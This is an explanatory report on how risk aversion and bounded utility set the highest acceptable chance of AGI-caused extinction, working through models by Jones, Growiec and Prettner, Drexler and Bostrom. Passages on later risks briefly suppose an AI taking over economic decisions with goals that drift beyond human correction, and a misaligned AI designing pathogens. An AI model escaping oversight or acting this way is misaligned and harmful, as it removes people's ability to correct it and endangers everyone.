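# Risk Aversion, Bounded Utility and the Value of an Enormous AGI Prize

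## How the size of a prize translates into acceptable risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or surpass people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Companies in several countries are competing to build it, and governments care who gets there first. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has emphasized the importance of beating China. The winner may gain unprecedented wealth, but the attempt may also cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, including the winner. Decision theory and economics can help assess how large a chance of catastrophe such a prize could justify. The answer depends heavily on how the prize's value grows with its size.

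The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that a fully automated economy could grow by 20 to 30% a year, about the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware, compared with 1.75% without such automation. Consumption would grow a thousandfold in roughly 23 to 35 years at the faster rates, rather than in nearly four centuries at 1.75%. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the technology researcher Eric Drexler also invited his audience to imagine a thousandfold gain.

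Estimates of the risk vary widely. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told TVW that the median view among AI researchers in one survey is about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic puts the chance above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about 50%. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, offers no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as reported by Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers fears of an AI takeover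 overblown and worries more about centralized control of the technology. These are all personal judgements, because there are no past AGI launches from which to calculate a frequency. Even an agreed probability would not settle whether the risk is worth taking.

### Utility, concavity and boundedness

The standard tool for that second question is expected utility theory. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person prefers. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Under the theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) credits the theory's most influential foundation to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they showed that anyone whose preferences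 among gambles satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The conditions are that the person can compare any two gambles, that the preferences are not circular, that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their order unchanged, and a continuity condition, discussed below.

A utility function is concave when each additional unit of a good, such as money, adds less utility than the one before. A person with a concave utility function is risk-averse about that good and prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. A bounded utility function never exceeds some ceiling, however much of the good the person has.

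The two properties are easy to confuse, but the difference between them matters a great deal for very large prizes. The distinction is nearly three centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes how Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713 posed the puzzle of a game whose average payout is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play it. In the usual version, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives 2 coins if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Gabriel Cramér proposed two solutions in a letter of 1728. The first put a ceiling on the value of money, because he thought a sensible man gets no more from an astronomical sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. Expecting resistance to that, he added a second, in which the value of money grows as its square root, without limit. Ten years later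 Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm instead.

Square-root and logarithmic utility functions are concave, and either one makes the original game worth only a modest amount. But neither has a ceiling, so, as Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, expected utility becomes infinite again if the payouts grow fast enough to offset the declining value of money. For a person with logarithmic utility, payouts of e raised to the power 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough. If utility has a ceiling, expected utility stays finite however large the payouts are.

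Economists usually work with a family of functions that contains both kinds. Its name is CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion, and the economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes it as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1,

where c is consumption, ū is a constant and γ (gamma) measures the curvature. "Constant relative" means that a person's attitude to staking a given fraction of consumption is the same whether that person is rich or poor. At γ = 0 the function is a straight line. At γ = 1 it is logarithmic, so that going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth exactly as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Up to and including γ = 1 the function has no upper limit; above 1 the power term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, and utility approaches ū without ever passing it.

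Suppose a coin flip permanently doubles a person's consumption on heads and cuts it on tails. A person with γ = 0 accepts the flip even if tails cuts consumption to almost nothing, a person with γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) accepts if the cut is less than half, and a person with γ = 2 accepts if it is less than a third. If heads instead brings unlimited wealth, the person with γ = 1 accepts any cut short of total loss, but the person with γ = 2 still refuses to risk more than half.

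### The risk cutoff

The AGI gamble, in its barest form, has three outcomes: the status quo, the prize and the catastrophe. Someone who declines keeps the status quo. Someone who accepts gets the catastrophe with probability p and the prize with probability 1 − p. If catastrophe has utility zero, accepting is better when

(1 − p) × u(prize) > u(status quo),

which rearranges to

p < 1 − u(status quo) / u(prize).

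The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the gamble is still worth taking. The cutoff is 50% if the prize has twice the utility of the status quo, and about 9% if it has a tenth more.

Catastrophe need not sit at zero. Utility scales resemble temperature scales, in that one can shift the zero or change the size of a degree without altering any choice. With an arbitrary zero the cutoff becomes

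[u(prize) − u(status quo)] / [u(prize) − u(catastrophe)].

The largest acceptable risk of catastrophe is the gain in utility from the present to the prize, divided by the difference in utility between catastrophe and the prize. A person who already has most of what life can offer has little left to gain and should accept little risk.

The continuity condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees that such a cutoff exists. It requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who wants the prize but would refuse it at any risk of extinction, however small, violates this condition. They in effect treat extinction as infinitely bad, and ordinary expected utility theory does not allow infinite values.

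### A thousandfold and a millionfold prize

An example shows how much the shape of the function matters. The arithmetic is this report's own, but its one empirical input comes from Jones. He starts from a common American figure for the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. The figure is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, or $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. In symbols, u(c) / [u′(c) × c] = 6 at today's level of consumption, where u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption.

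Let today's consumption be 1 and the utility of death be 0. Three functions that meet Jones's condition are u = 5 + c (linear), u = 6 + ln c (logarithmic) and u = 7 − 1/c (γ = 2). At today's consumption, each has a utility of 6 and a slope of 1, so three people with these functions would make almost the same choices when little is at stake. For example, all of them would accept a 1% risk of death for a permanent rise in consumption of a little over 6%. For large prizes, the risks they would accept differ widely.

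| Utility function | Concave | Bounded above | Cutoff for a thousandfold prize | Cutoff for a millionfold prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 5 + c | no | no | about 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| u = 6 + ln c | yes | no | 53.5% | 69.7% |
| u = 7 − 1/c | yes | yes | 14.3% | 14.3% |

In the logarithmic row, a thousandfold prize has a utility of 6 + ln 1,000, or 12.9, so the cutoff is 1 − 6/12.9, or 53.5%. Another factor of a thousand adds 6.9 units of utility and raises the cutoff to 69.7%. With γ = 2, the thousandfold prize already has a utility of 6.999, just below its upper limit of 7, so another factor of a thousand adds almost nothing and the cutoff can never rise above one in seven.

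A person whose utility has a ceiling may still accept large risks if the ceiling is far above their present utility. With γ = 1.1 and the same value of life, utility is bounded, yet the cutoff is 45% for a thousandfold prize and approaches 62.5% as the prize grows without limit. For any γ above 1, the cutoff can rise no higher than 1 / [1 + 6(γ − 1)], which is 25% at γ = 1.5 and under 8% at γ = 3. Unbounded utility can also rule out very high risks for any realistic prize. Under the logarithmic function, a 90% risk would require a prize of about 3 × 10²³ times today's consumption.

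The example simplifies by assuming that the prize arrives at once and lasts, that nothing improves for those who decline it, and that winning doesn't lengthen anyone's life. Jones's own model adds ordinary economic growth and longer lives, so its cutoffs differ.

### What being alive today is worth

The number 6 affects the results in the table as much as the choice of curve does. It is the difference in utility between the gambler's present life and death, which is what the gambler stands to lose. Jones points out that for γ above 1, the power term in the CRRA formula is negative at every level of consumption. Without the constant ū, a person with this utility function would prefer death, which has a utility of zero, to any life. Many economic problems can leave out the constant because nobody in them dies. Here it is necessary, and its size has to come from evidence about how people trade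 money against survival.

If a year of life were worth only two years' consumption, the cutoffs for a thousandfold prize would rise to 77.5% under logarithmic utility and 33.3% with γ = 2. If it were worth twelve years' consumption, they would fall to 36.5% and 7.7%. Jones also observes that people on low incomes have more to gain from higher living standards and would be readier than the rich to gamble for them. With u = 7 − 1/c, someone living on half the average would accept a risk of up to 28.6% for unlimited wealth, while someone living on twice the average would accept at most 7.1%.

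Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at bare subsistence, so that life at that level has the same utility as death. Their utility function is u(C) = [C^(1−θ) − 1] / (1 − θ), where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and θ is their symbol for γ. With θ = 2, the highest risk of immediate extinction that they find tolerable is about 0.001%, for growth rates of up to 40% a year. This is roughly ten thousand times lower than the 14.3% in the table above, although the curvature is the same.

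Most of the gap comes from the zero point. Their results imply that today's consumption enters the calculation at roughly 47,000 times subsistence, apparently because consumption is measured in dollars a year and subsistence is set at one dollar. A person that far above subsistence already enjoys 99.998% of the utility the function allows. By Jones's measure, a year of that person's life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption instead of six. Nobody's behaviour suggests a value close to that, so the most extreme of these figures are weak evidence for caution. The problem affects their logarithmic case less. The same starting point there makes a year of life worth about eleven years' consumption, and the tolerable risks range from under 6% to 91%, depending on growth and how heavily the planner discounts the future.

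The zero assigned to extinction has so far stood for the decision maker's own death and nothing more. Jones acknowledges that his model does the same. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he grants that their view could justify lower cutoffs. If someone regards extinction as twice as great a loss as their own death, the distance at stake doubles from 6 to 12, and the cutoffs drop to the same 36.5% and 7.7% as before.

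### Lone choosers and contestants

The analysis so far assumes a lone chooser who can decline the gamble and keep the status quo. A company or government in a race may not have that option, because its rival may take the gamble anyway. Economists model such rivalries as contests, in which each side raises its chance of winning by spending resources or effort it cannot recover. If one contestant drops out, its rival may race alone, leaving everybody in much the same danger and the contestant that dropped out with no chance of the prize.

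In that situation the cutoff formula no longer applies as it stands. Suppose that the rival will proceed whatever happens, and that a second entrant leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged. The factor 1 − p then multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels, so joining the race looks better at any risk short of certainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar cancellation for the timing of deployment, in which a catastrophe that strikes every player equally deters none of them, however large it is. Both assumptions are disputable, since a rival might stop if the other side stopped, and an extra competitor might raise the risk by making everyone hurry. But a person with a low cutoff when choosing alone can still join a race, so evidence about utility functions is not enough to predict what the builders of AGI will do.

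Three positions on the AGI gamble draw on these ideas. Jones argues that a society whose utility levels off quickly should accept only a small risk of extinction for higher consumption, even if the consumption is infinite. Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that rivals who face a thousandfold expansion of resources should divide it, because a fair share is worth nearly as much to each as the whole and fighting could destroy everything. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superhuman AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that people now alive, who will die of aging or disease without it, could rationally accept a much higher risk if only their own interests count.

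## The case for caution: even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk

The most developed argument for accepting little risk comes from Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, which first circulated in 2023. It contains two models. In the first, society can switch an advanced AI on and later off, and must decide how long to run it. In the second, society gambles once and for all. Both models value a year of life at six years' consumption, as above.

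### How long to run a dangerous technology

Suppose that consumption grows at a rate g for every year the AI runs, and that each year carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society picks T, learns immediately whether it has survived, and if so consumes the higher amount for ever. Expected utility is then proportional to

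e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), the added chance of losing everything. It brings g × c × u′(c), the utility of the extra consumption. The best time to stop is when the two are equal, which gives the stopping rule

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) × c].

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and it equals 6 today. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they multiply both the cost and the benefit.

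People eventually want to stop running the AI because v(c) rises as they get richer: they have more to lose, and extra consumption does less for them. If today's consumption is 1, then v(c) is 6 + ln c under logarithmic utility and 7c − 1 with γ = 2. Jones supposes that AI brings growth of 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, so g/δ is 10. Society should then run the AI until v(c) reaches 10, when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, ln c must rise by 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, consumption must grow by only 57%.

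| γ | Consumption at the stop (today = 1) | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ falls to 5, which is below today's value of life of 6, so society should never switch the AI on. This holds for logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and for the more cautious functions (γ above 1), because in both cases the decision to start depends only on today's value of life. At 10% growth, society should not start if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%.

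The curvature of the utility function determines when a society should stop running the AI. If growth is 30% a year and the annual risk of extinction is again 1%, a society with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 80 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it would stop after about five years, at a total risk just under 5%, which is hardly more than it would accept at 10% growth.

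Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. The model also has no ordinary economic growth, so a society that never runs the AI stays at today's level of consumption forever. The second model removes both limitations.

### A single gamble on infinite consumption

In the second model, adopting AI kills everyone at once with some probability. If it doesn't, consumption grows faster forever. A society that rejects AI keeps growing at the ordinary 2% a year. Jones no longer needs to guess the risk, because he solves for the highest risk worth taking.

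His measure of welfare adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and gives later dates less weight. The effective discount rate, r, is the planner's rate of time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate, and he sets it at 2%. For γ above 1, welfare per person alive today is

ū/r − [1/(γ − 1)] / [r + (γ − 1)g].

The first term is the value of living at the utility ceiling forever. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which shrinks as consumption grows.

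To give AI the best possible case, Jones assumes a singularity on the first day, meaning growth so explosive that consumption becomes infinite. The shortfall then disappears. With γ = 2 the ceiling ū is 7, so a successful singularity is worth 7/0.02 = 350. Declining is worth 325, because the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. The cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or about 7.1%.

Without ordinary growth, the shortfall from declining would be 50 instead of 25, and the cutoff would be the static 14.3% found earlier. Growth of 2% a year halves it, because people who decline the gamble move towards the ceiling anyway. The general formula for the singularity cutoff separates the two effects:

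1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v(c₀)] × r / [r + (γ − 1)g₀],

where g₀ is ordinary growth. The first factor is the static cutoff. The second is the fraction of the shortfall that ordinary growth would leave in place.

| γ | Singularity, no ordinary growth | Singularity, 2% ordinary growth | AI growth of 10%, 2% ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 94.3% | 93.4% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 7.1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

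When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, so the singularity cutoff is 100% and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that most economic work uses γ above 1, although disliking a conclusion is weak evidence about anyone's actual utility function.

In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones said that growth of 10% a year would be "just as good as a singularity". This is roughly right for γ of 2 or 3, where going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only one or two percentage points. When utility is close to logarithmic, the same change raises the cutoff by 58 percentage points.

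The cutoff also depends on how well society would do without AGI. Growiec and Prettner point out that aging populations and diminishing returns to research may slow ordinary growth. If growth fell to 1% a year, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to 9.5%. With no growth at all, it would be at most 14.3%. All these figures assume that AI does not change death rates. If AI halved them, Jones's cutoffs would rise several-fold, a larger effect than that of slower growth.

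### Rich and poor, present and future

Under the stopping rule, too, the rich should be more cautious than the poor. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone living on half the average and 13 to someone living on twice the average. At 10% growth and 1% yearly risk, both would want to stop the AI once their own consumption reached 1.57 times today's average. The poorer person would therefore run it for more than 11 years and accept an 11% chance of death, while the richer person, already past that level, would never start it. In the singularity gamble, the poorer person would accept a risk of up to 14.3% and the richer person up to 3.6%.

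Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries might for this reason tolerate more risk than wealthy ones. This assumes that the growth would reach them and that the utility function still holds at much lower levels of consumption. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that level utility is negative, which means life is worse than death. Many people live on less and want to go on living, so the function cannot be right for the world's poorest. The comparison is more believable within a rich country.

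A lower discount rate also reduces the singularity cutoff. Cutting the effective rate from 2% to 0.55% lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ = 3. At a rate of 0.1%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be under 0.7%, and it goes to zero as the rate does. With bounded utility, a society that declines the gamble eventually gets close to the ceiling through ordinary growth, so the singularity only gets it there sooner. A planner who gives the distant future nearly full weight would therefore be risking an almost endless good future for a temporary gain.

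Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient society would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but in their results this is true only when utility has no ceiling. At 30% growth under logarithmic utility, the tolerable risk rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. With their θ (Jones's γ) at 1.5, the same fall in the discount rate lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Logarithmic utility keeps rising with consumption, so the gap in utility between a society growing at 30% and one growing at 1.75% keeps widening, and a patient planner gives more weight to the later years when it is largest. With bounded utility, the gap closes as both societies approach the ceiling, so those later years add little to the case for taking the risk.

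### Risks that arrive later

Jones assumes that the whole risk comes on the day society adopts AI. Growiec and Prettner think this is too simple. They expect a fully automated economy to run faster than people can supervise it, so an AI would have to take over the main decisions. Its goals might be wrong from the start, or they might suit people at first and then go wrong as circumstances change, with nobody able to correct them.

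Their preferred case has θ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after the takeover. With these values, the planner tolerates an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. This figure depends on the same implausible zero point as their more extreme figure for θ = 2. With the same θ, growth and discount rate but Jones's value of life, the cutoff is about 16%, more than fifty times higher. Their conclusion therefore depends more on the choice of zero point than on the choice of θ.

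The planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% discount rate, everything beyond that date makes up about 0.28% of the total value of the future, so this is the same risk tolerance expressed as a date. With Jones's value of life, the date would be about 63 years after the takeover. Readers who find it monstrous to give up all later generations for six decades of plenty have reason to object to the discount rate.

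The results are harsher if the danger grows with the economy. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner with θ of 1.5 or 2 would essentially never build the AI if the yearly chance of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption. If that chance eventually levels off, the planner with θ = 1.5 accepts a long-run risk of at most about 0.009% a year. Both results depend on the same zero point, but their direction makes sense because people with bounded utility get most of the benefit early, while the danger continues for as long as the AI is in charge. In Jones's first model, people could switch the AI off once they had most of the benefit, but they can't do that after a takeover.

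### When standing still is dangerous

The comparisons so far assume that the world without AGI is safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that it isn't if risky technology already exists. A society that stopped developing today would keep its nuclear weapons and face some chance of destroying itself every year. Further development could produce technical remedies sooner. It would also make people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety.

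They call the second effect an existential risk Kuznets curve, after an idea in economics that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Here the yearly risk rises while a society is advanced enough to threaten itself but too poor to pay much for protection, and later falls. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth can lower total risk because, although it makes each year more dangerous, it leaves fewer years before a society is rich enough to concentrate on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

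In this model, society spends on safety because the value of life rises with consumption, which is also what makes Jones's society cautious. The sacrifice can be very large. In Growiec and Prettner's summary of the model, humanity escapes eventual extinction only if the share of output that people consume falls towards zero fast enough.

Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. That leaves a little under 0.1% a year for all other dangers. By a rough calculation, if a singularity removed a background risk of 0.1% a year, Jones's cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to 11.7%. That is a sizeable increase, but it requires AI to eliminate every other threat to human survival. Growiec and Prettner reply that these threats are tiny compared with the danger from a misaligned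 AI, and that AI could also increase them, for example by designing pathogens.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's *Existential risk and growth* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, states that faster development lowers the overall chance of catastrophe unless policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds enough risk. An AGI launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone might well add that much risk, so the argument is stronger for ordinary technological progress than for the gamble Jones analyses.

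The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, according to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*. Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model links danger to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Without the link to consumption, the model gives little reason to expect a richer society to reduce the danger.

### Waiting and paying for safety

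In Jones's second model, society must either adopt AI now or never adopt it. In practice, a society might wait while researchers make the technology safer, and Jones acknowledges that this could be the best choice. His cutoffs would then apply once further waiting no longer reduced the risk.

The option to wait can matter more than the cutoff. With γ = 2, a 5% risk from a singularity now is low enough to accept if the only alternative is never having one. But if each year of safety work lowers the risk by a tenth, it would fall to 4.5% after one year. Waiting that year loses about 0.65 units of expected utility, because people get 6 units for certain instead of a 95% chance of 7. It also cuts the risk to a future worth 350 units by half a percentage point, which gains 1.75 units, so the planner should wait. At this rate of progress, waiting is better whenever the current risk is above about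 2.4%, a third of the now-or-never cutoff. If the risk started at 10%, the best delay would be about 18 years, which would bring the risk below 2%.

The rate of progress in this example is invented, and nobody knows how quickly a pause would reduce the danger. Some safety research may need the more advanced systems that a pause would postpone. If safety work lowered the risk by only 1% a year, the planner would wait only at risks above 9.5%, which the planner would reject even in a now-or-never choice. The planner also counts newborns as replacing people who die during the delay, and those who die might not consider that fair.

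Society can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI regardless and asks how much income people should devote to making it safer. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at the usual $10 million and annual consumption is about $56,000 per person, V is around 180. Even with a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, the formula justifies spending about 1.8% of national income.

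His main case starts from a 1% risk that strikes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. That share reflects only the interests of people alive now. Also giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises it to 29.5%.

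Jones does not know the true values of these quantities, so he also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values. On average, the best share of income to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1%. In about a third of the runs, however, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. The case for spending therefore depends on whether safety research works, and we cannot infer that from a high value of life.

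Growiec and Prettner arrive at far larger sums than Jones. Under logarithmic utility and their usual growth and discount rates, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Replacing their zero point with Jones's value of life lowers the share only to about 80%, because most of the value at stake lies in future growth. Their sums exceed Jones's mainly because they consider a larger risk, assume an enormous future, and treat the payment as certain to remove the whole danger.

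Logarithmic utility thus supports enormous spending to avoid a 10% risk of extinction, even though in the same model it makes a 45% risk tolerable. A person can be willing to take the gamble and still want to spend heavily to improve its odds, even if their utility has no upper bound.

### One planner for everybody

Jones's second model includes future generations but still counts the death of a tenth of humanity the same as a one in ten chance of extinction. It assumes births are proportional to population, so losing a tenth of people now also removes a tenth of everyone who would have lived later. A real population can recover from that loss but not from extinction. If we count extinction as twice the loss that Jones's formula assigns to it, the singularity cutoffs fall from 7.1% to 3.7% with γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 1.3% with γ = 3.

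Growiec and Prettner agree that people may reasonably accept more risk of their own death than of extinction, since individuals can leave descendants. They suggest that a higher discount rate could capture this extra aversion to extinction. But in their own results for bounded utility, a higher discount rate generally increases the one-off risk that the planner will accept at the start.

A more serious problem is that no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. Jones similarly told SIEPR that entrepreneurs may accept gambles the average person would refuse. Rivalry could push even cautious people to go ahead. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of conquest can drive spending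 on dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes. People value life more as they grow richer, but this offers little protection if each side expects to lose everything by falling behind.

At the end of his paper on safety spending, Jones writes that the AI companies' actions impose huge costs on others and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research, but leaves the question open.

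## The case for sharing: half of an enormous prize is nearly as good as all of it

Jones compares the prize with the status quo, but two rivals who could both build AGI could also agree in advance to divide what it produces. Drexler (2018) argues that if the prize is large enough, dividing it is the better choice even for someone who cares nothing about the other side. He calls a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer "Paretotopia", after the economists' term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that helps somebody and harms nobody.

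### From a fixed pie to a thousandfold one

Drexler's talk starts with two parties dividing one unit of resources. Whatever one gains the other loses, so their interests conflict. He then lets the total grow by 50%. If each party began with half a unit and one now takes 90% of the total, that party ends up with 1.35 units and the other with 0.15, less than a third of what it had before. The parties therefore still have strong reason to compete. If the total grows a thousandfold, a 90% share is 900 units, but the other party gets 100 units, which is 200 times what it started with.

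Drexler redraws these cases on a logarithmic scale, so that distances on the diagram represent utility. Dividing the 50% expansion equally raises each side's utility by 0.41, and going on to take 90% adds another 0.59, which is more than the growth added. Dividing the thousandfold expansion equally adds 6.91, and taking 90% still adds only 0.59. Drexler adds that "greed brings risk", because an attempt to take nearly everything provokes a conflict that an offer to share would not. He concludes that, given this risk, trying to grab everything has a negative expected value.

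The logarithm is a slightly awkward choice for this argument because the benefit of taking 90% instead of half, 0.59, is small next to the gain from growth but just as large as it was when there was only one unit to divide. In a footnote to the later essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler notes that most people would be much more eager to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, although logarithmic utility treats the two as equal. He takes this to show the limits of utility functions that ignore a person's starting point. A more steeply curved function would also explain it. With γ = 2, the benefit of taking 90% instead of half is a thousand times smaller after the expansion than before it.

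The argument also requires people to see the whole expansion before they choose. Drexler says that decision makers must in effect face a single decision about the entire expansion, not a series of small ones. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5% a year, according to the essay, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes two centuries. The condition is demanding even if growth is much faster, because at 30% a year a leader who looks four years ahead sees less than a threefold increase.

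### All or half

Drexler does not say how small the risk must be before a grab becomes worthwhile. We can calculate this risk cutoff using the three utility functions introduced earlier, though the arithmetic is again this report's own. Suppose that a contestant who takes everything will consume a thousand times as much as today, and that the alternative is a guaranteed share. The cutoff is then 1 − u(share) / u(1,000).

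| Utility function | Alternative: today's consumption | Alternative: 1% of the prize | Alternative: 10% | Alternative: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 5 + c (linear) | 99.4% | 98.5% | 89.6% | 49.8% |
| u = 6 + ln c (logarithmic) | 53.5% | 35.7% | 17.8% | 5.4% |
| u = 7 − 1/c (γ = 2) | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.13% | 0.014% |

A person with linear utility would accept a risk of up to about 50% to get all of the prize instead of half. With logarithmic utility the limit is 5.4%, and with γ = 2 it is one in 7,000. These risks are in addition to any danger that AGI would pose even to partners who shared it, because that danger affects both options equally.

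The first column repeats the lone chooser's cutoffs. With γ = 2, a promise of 1% of the prize lowers the cutoff from 14.3% to 1.4%, because 1% of a thousandfold prize is still ten times today's consumption. So the two sides don't have to agree on what is fair, because even a lopsided offer removes most of the recipient's reason to gamble if the offer is reliable and the recipient's utility levels off fast enough.

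A grab can also fail without killing anyone. Suppose there is no risk of catastrophe and the loser keeps today's standard of living. A person with linear utility then needs about a 50% chance of winning to prefer a fight to an equal division. A person with logarithmic utility needs 90%, and a person with γ = 2 needs 99.9%.

### Goals that modest resources can satisfy

Nick Bostrom made a related argument in 2014. He noted that the observable universe contains more than one galaxy for every living person, and judged that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He called such preferences resource-satiable. He argued that people have them because the things they want for themselves mostly stop improving beyond some level of wealth; a billionaire, for example, does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire.

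Bostrom also saw that this could change if people could live as software. A thousand times more computing power might then buy a thousand times more subjective life, giving the rich something to spend their money on again. He still expected most people to prefer 2,000 extra years of life for certain to a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, which averages 3,000 years, but this is a guess because nobody has ever faced such a choice.

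Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, apply the idea of satiable goals to policy by considering a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth. Paying for it with 5% of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times the size of the one in 2017. In an economy a thousand times larger than in 2017, with the same population, it would cost under 0.4% of output. A winner who cared only slightly about other people could therefore make all of them rich while giving up almost nothing. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. They say that whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its output may hardly matter, but whether it gives away 0.1% or nothing could be crucial.

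Their second point is that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligent AI, so people who are risk-averse about wealth should welcome something like an insurance scheme that redistributes part of the gains. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* states the general principle that if two parties are risk-averse about their own wealth and their risks are not perfectly correlated, some risk-sharing deal is better for both than no deal. The risk of losing the race can be shared this way because one side's loss is the other's gain, but the risk of extinction can't, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. An agreement to share can reduce the risk of extinction only by changing how the contestants behave beforehand.

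### A contract to share the windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract of this kind for AI companies. Each company would commit in advance to donating a significant part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing.

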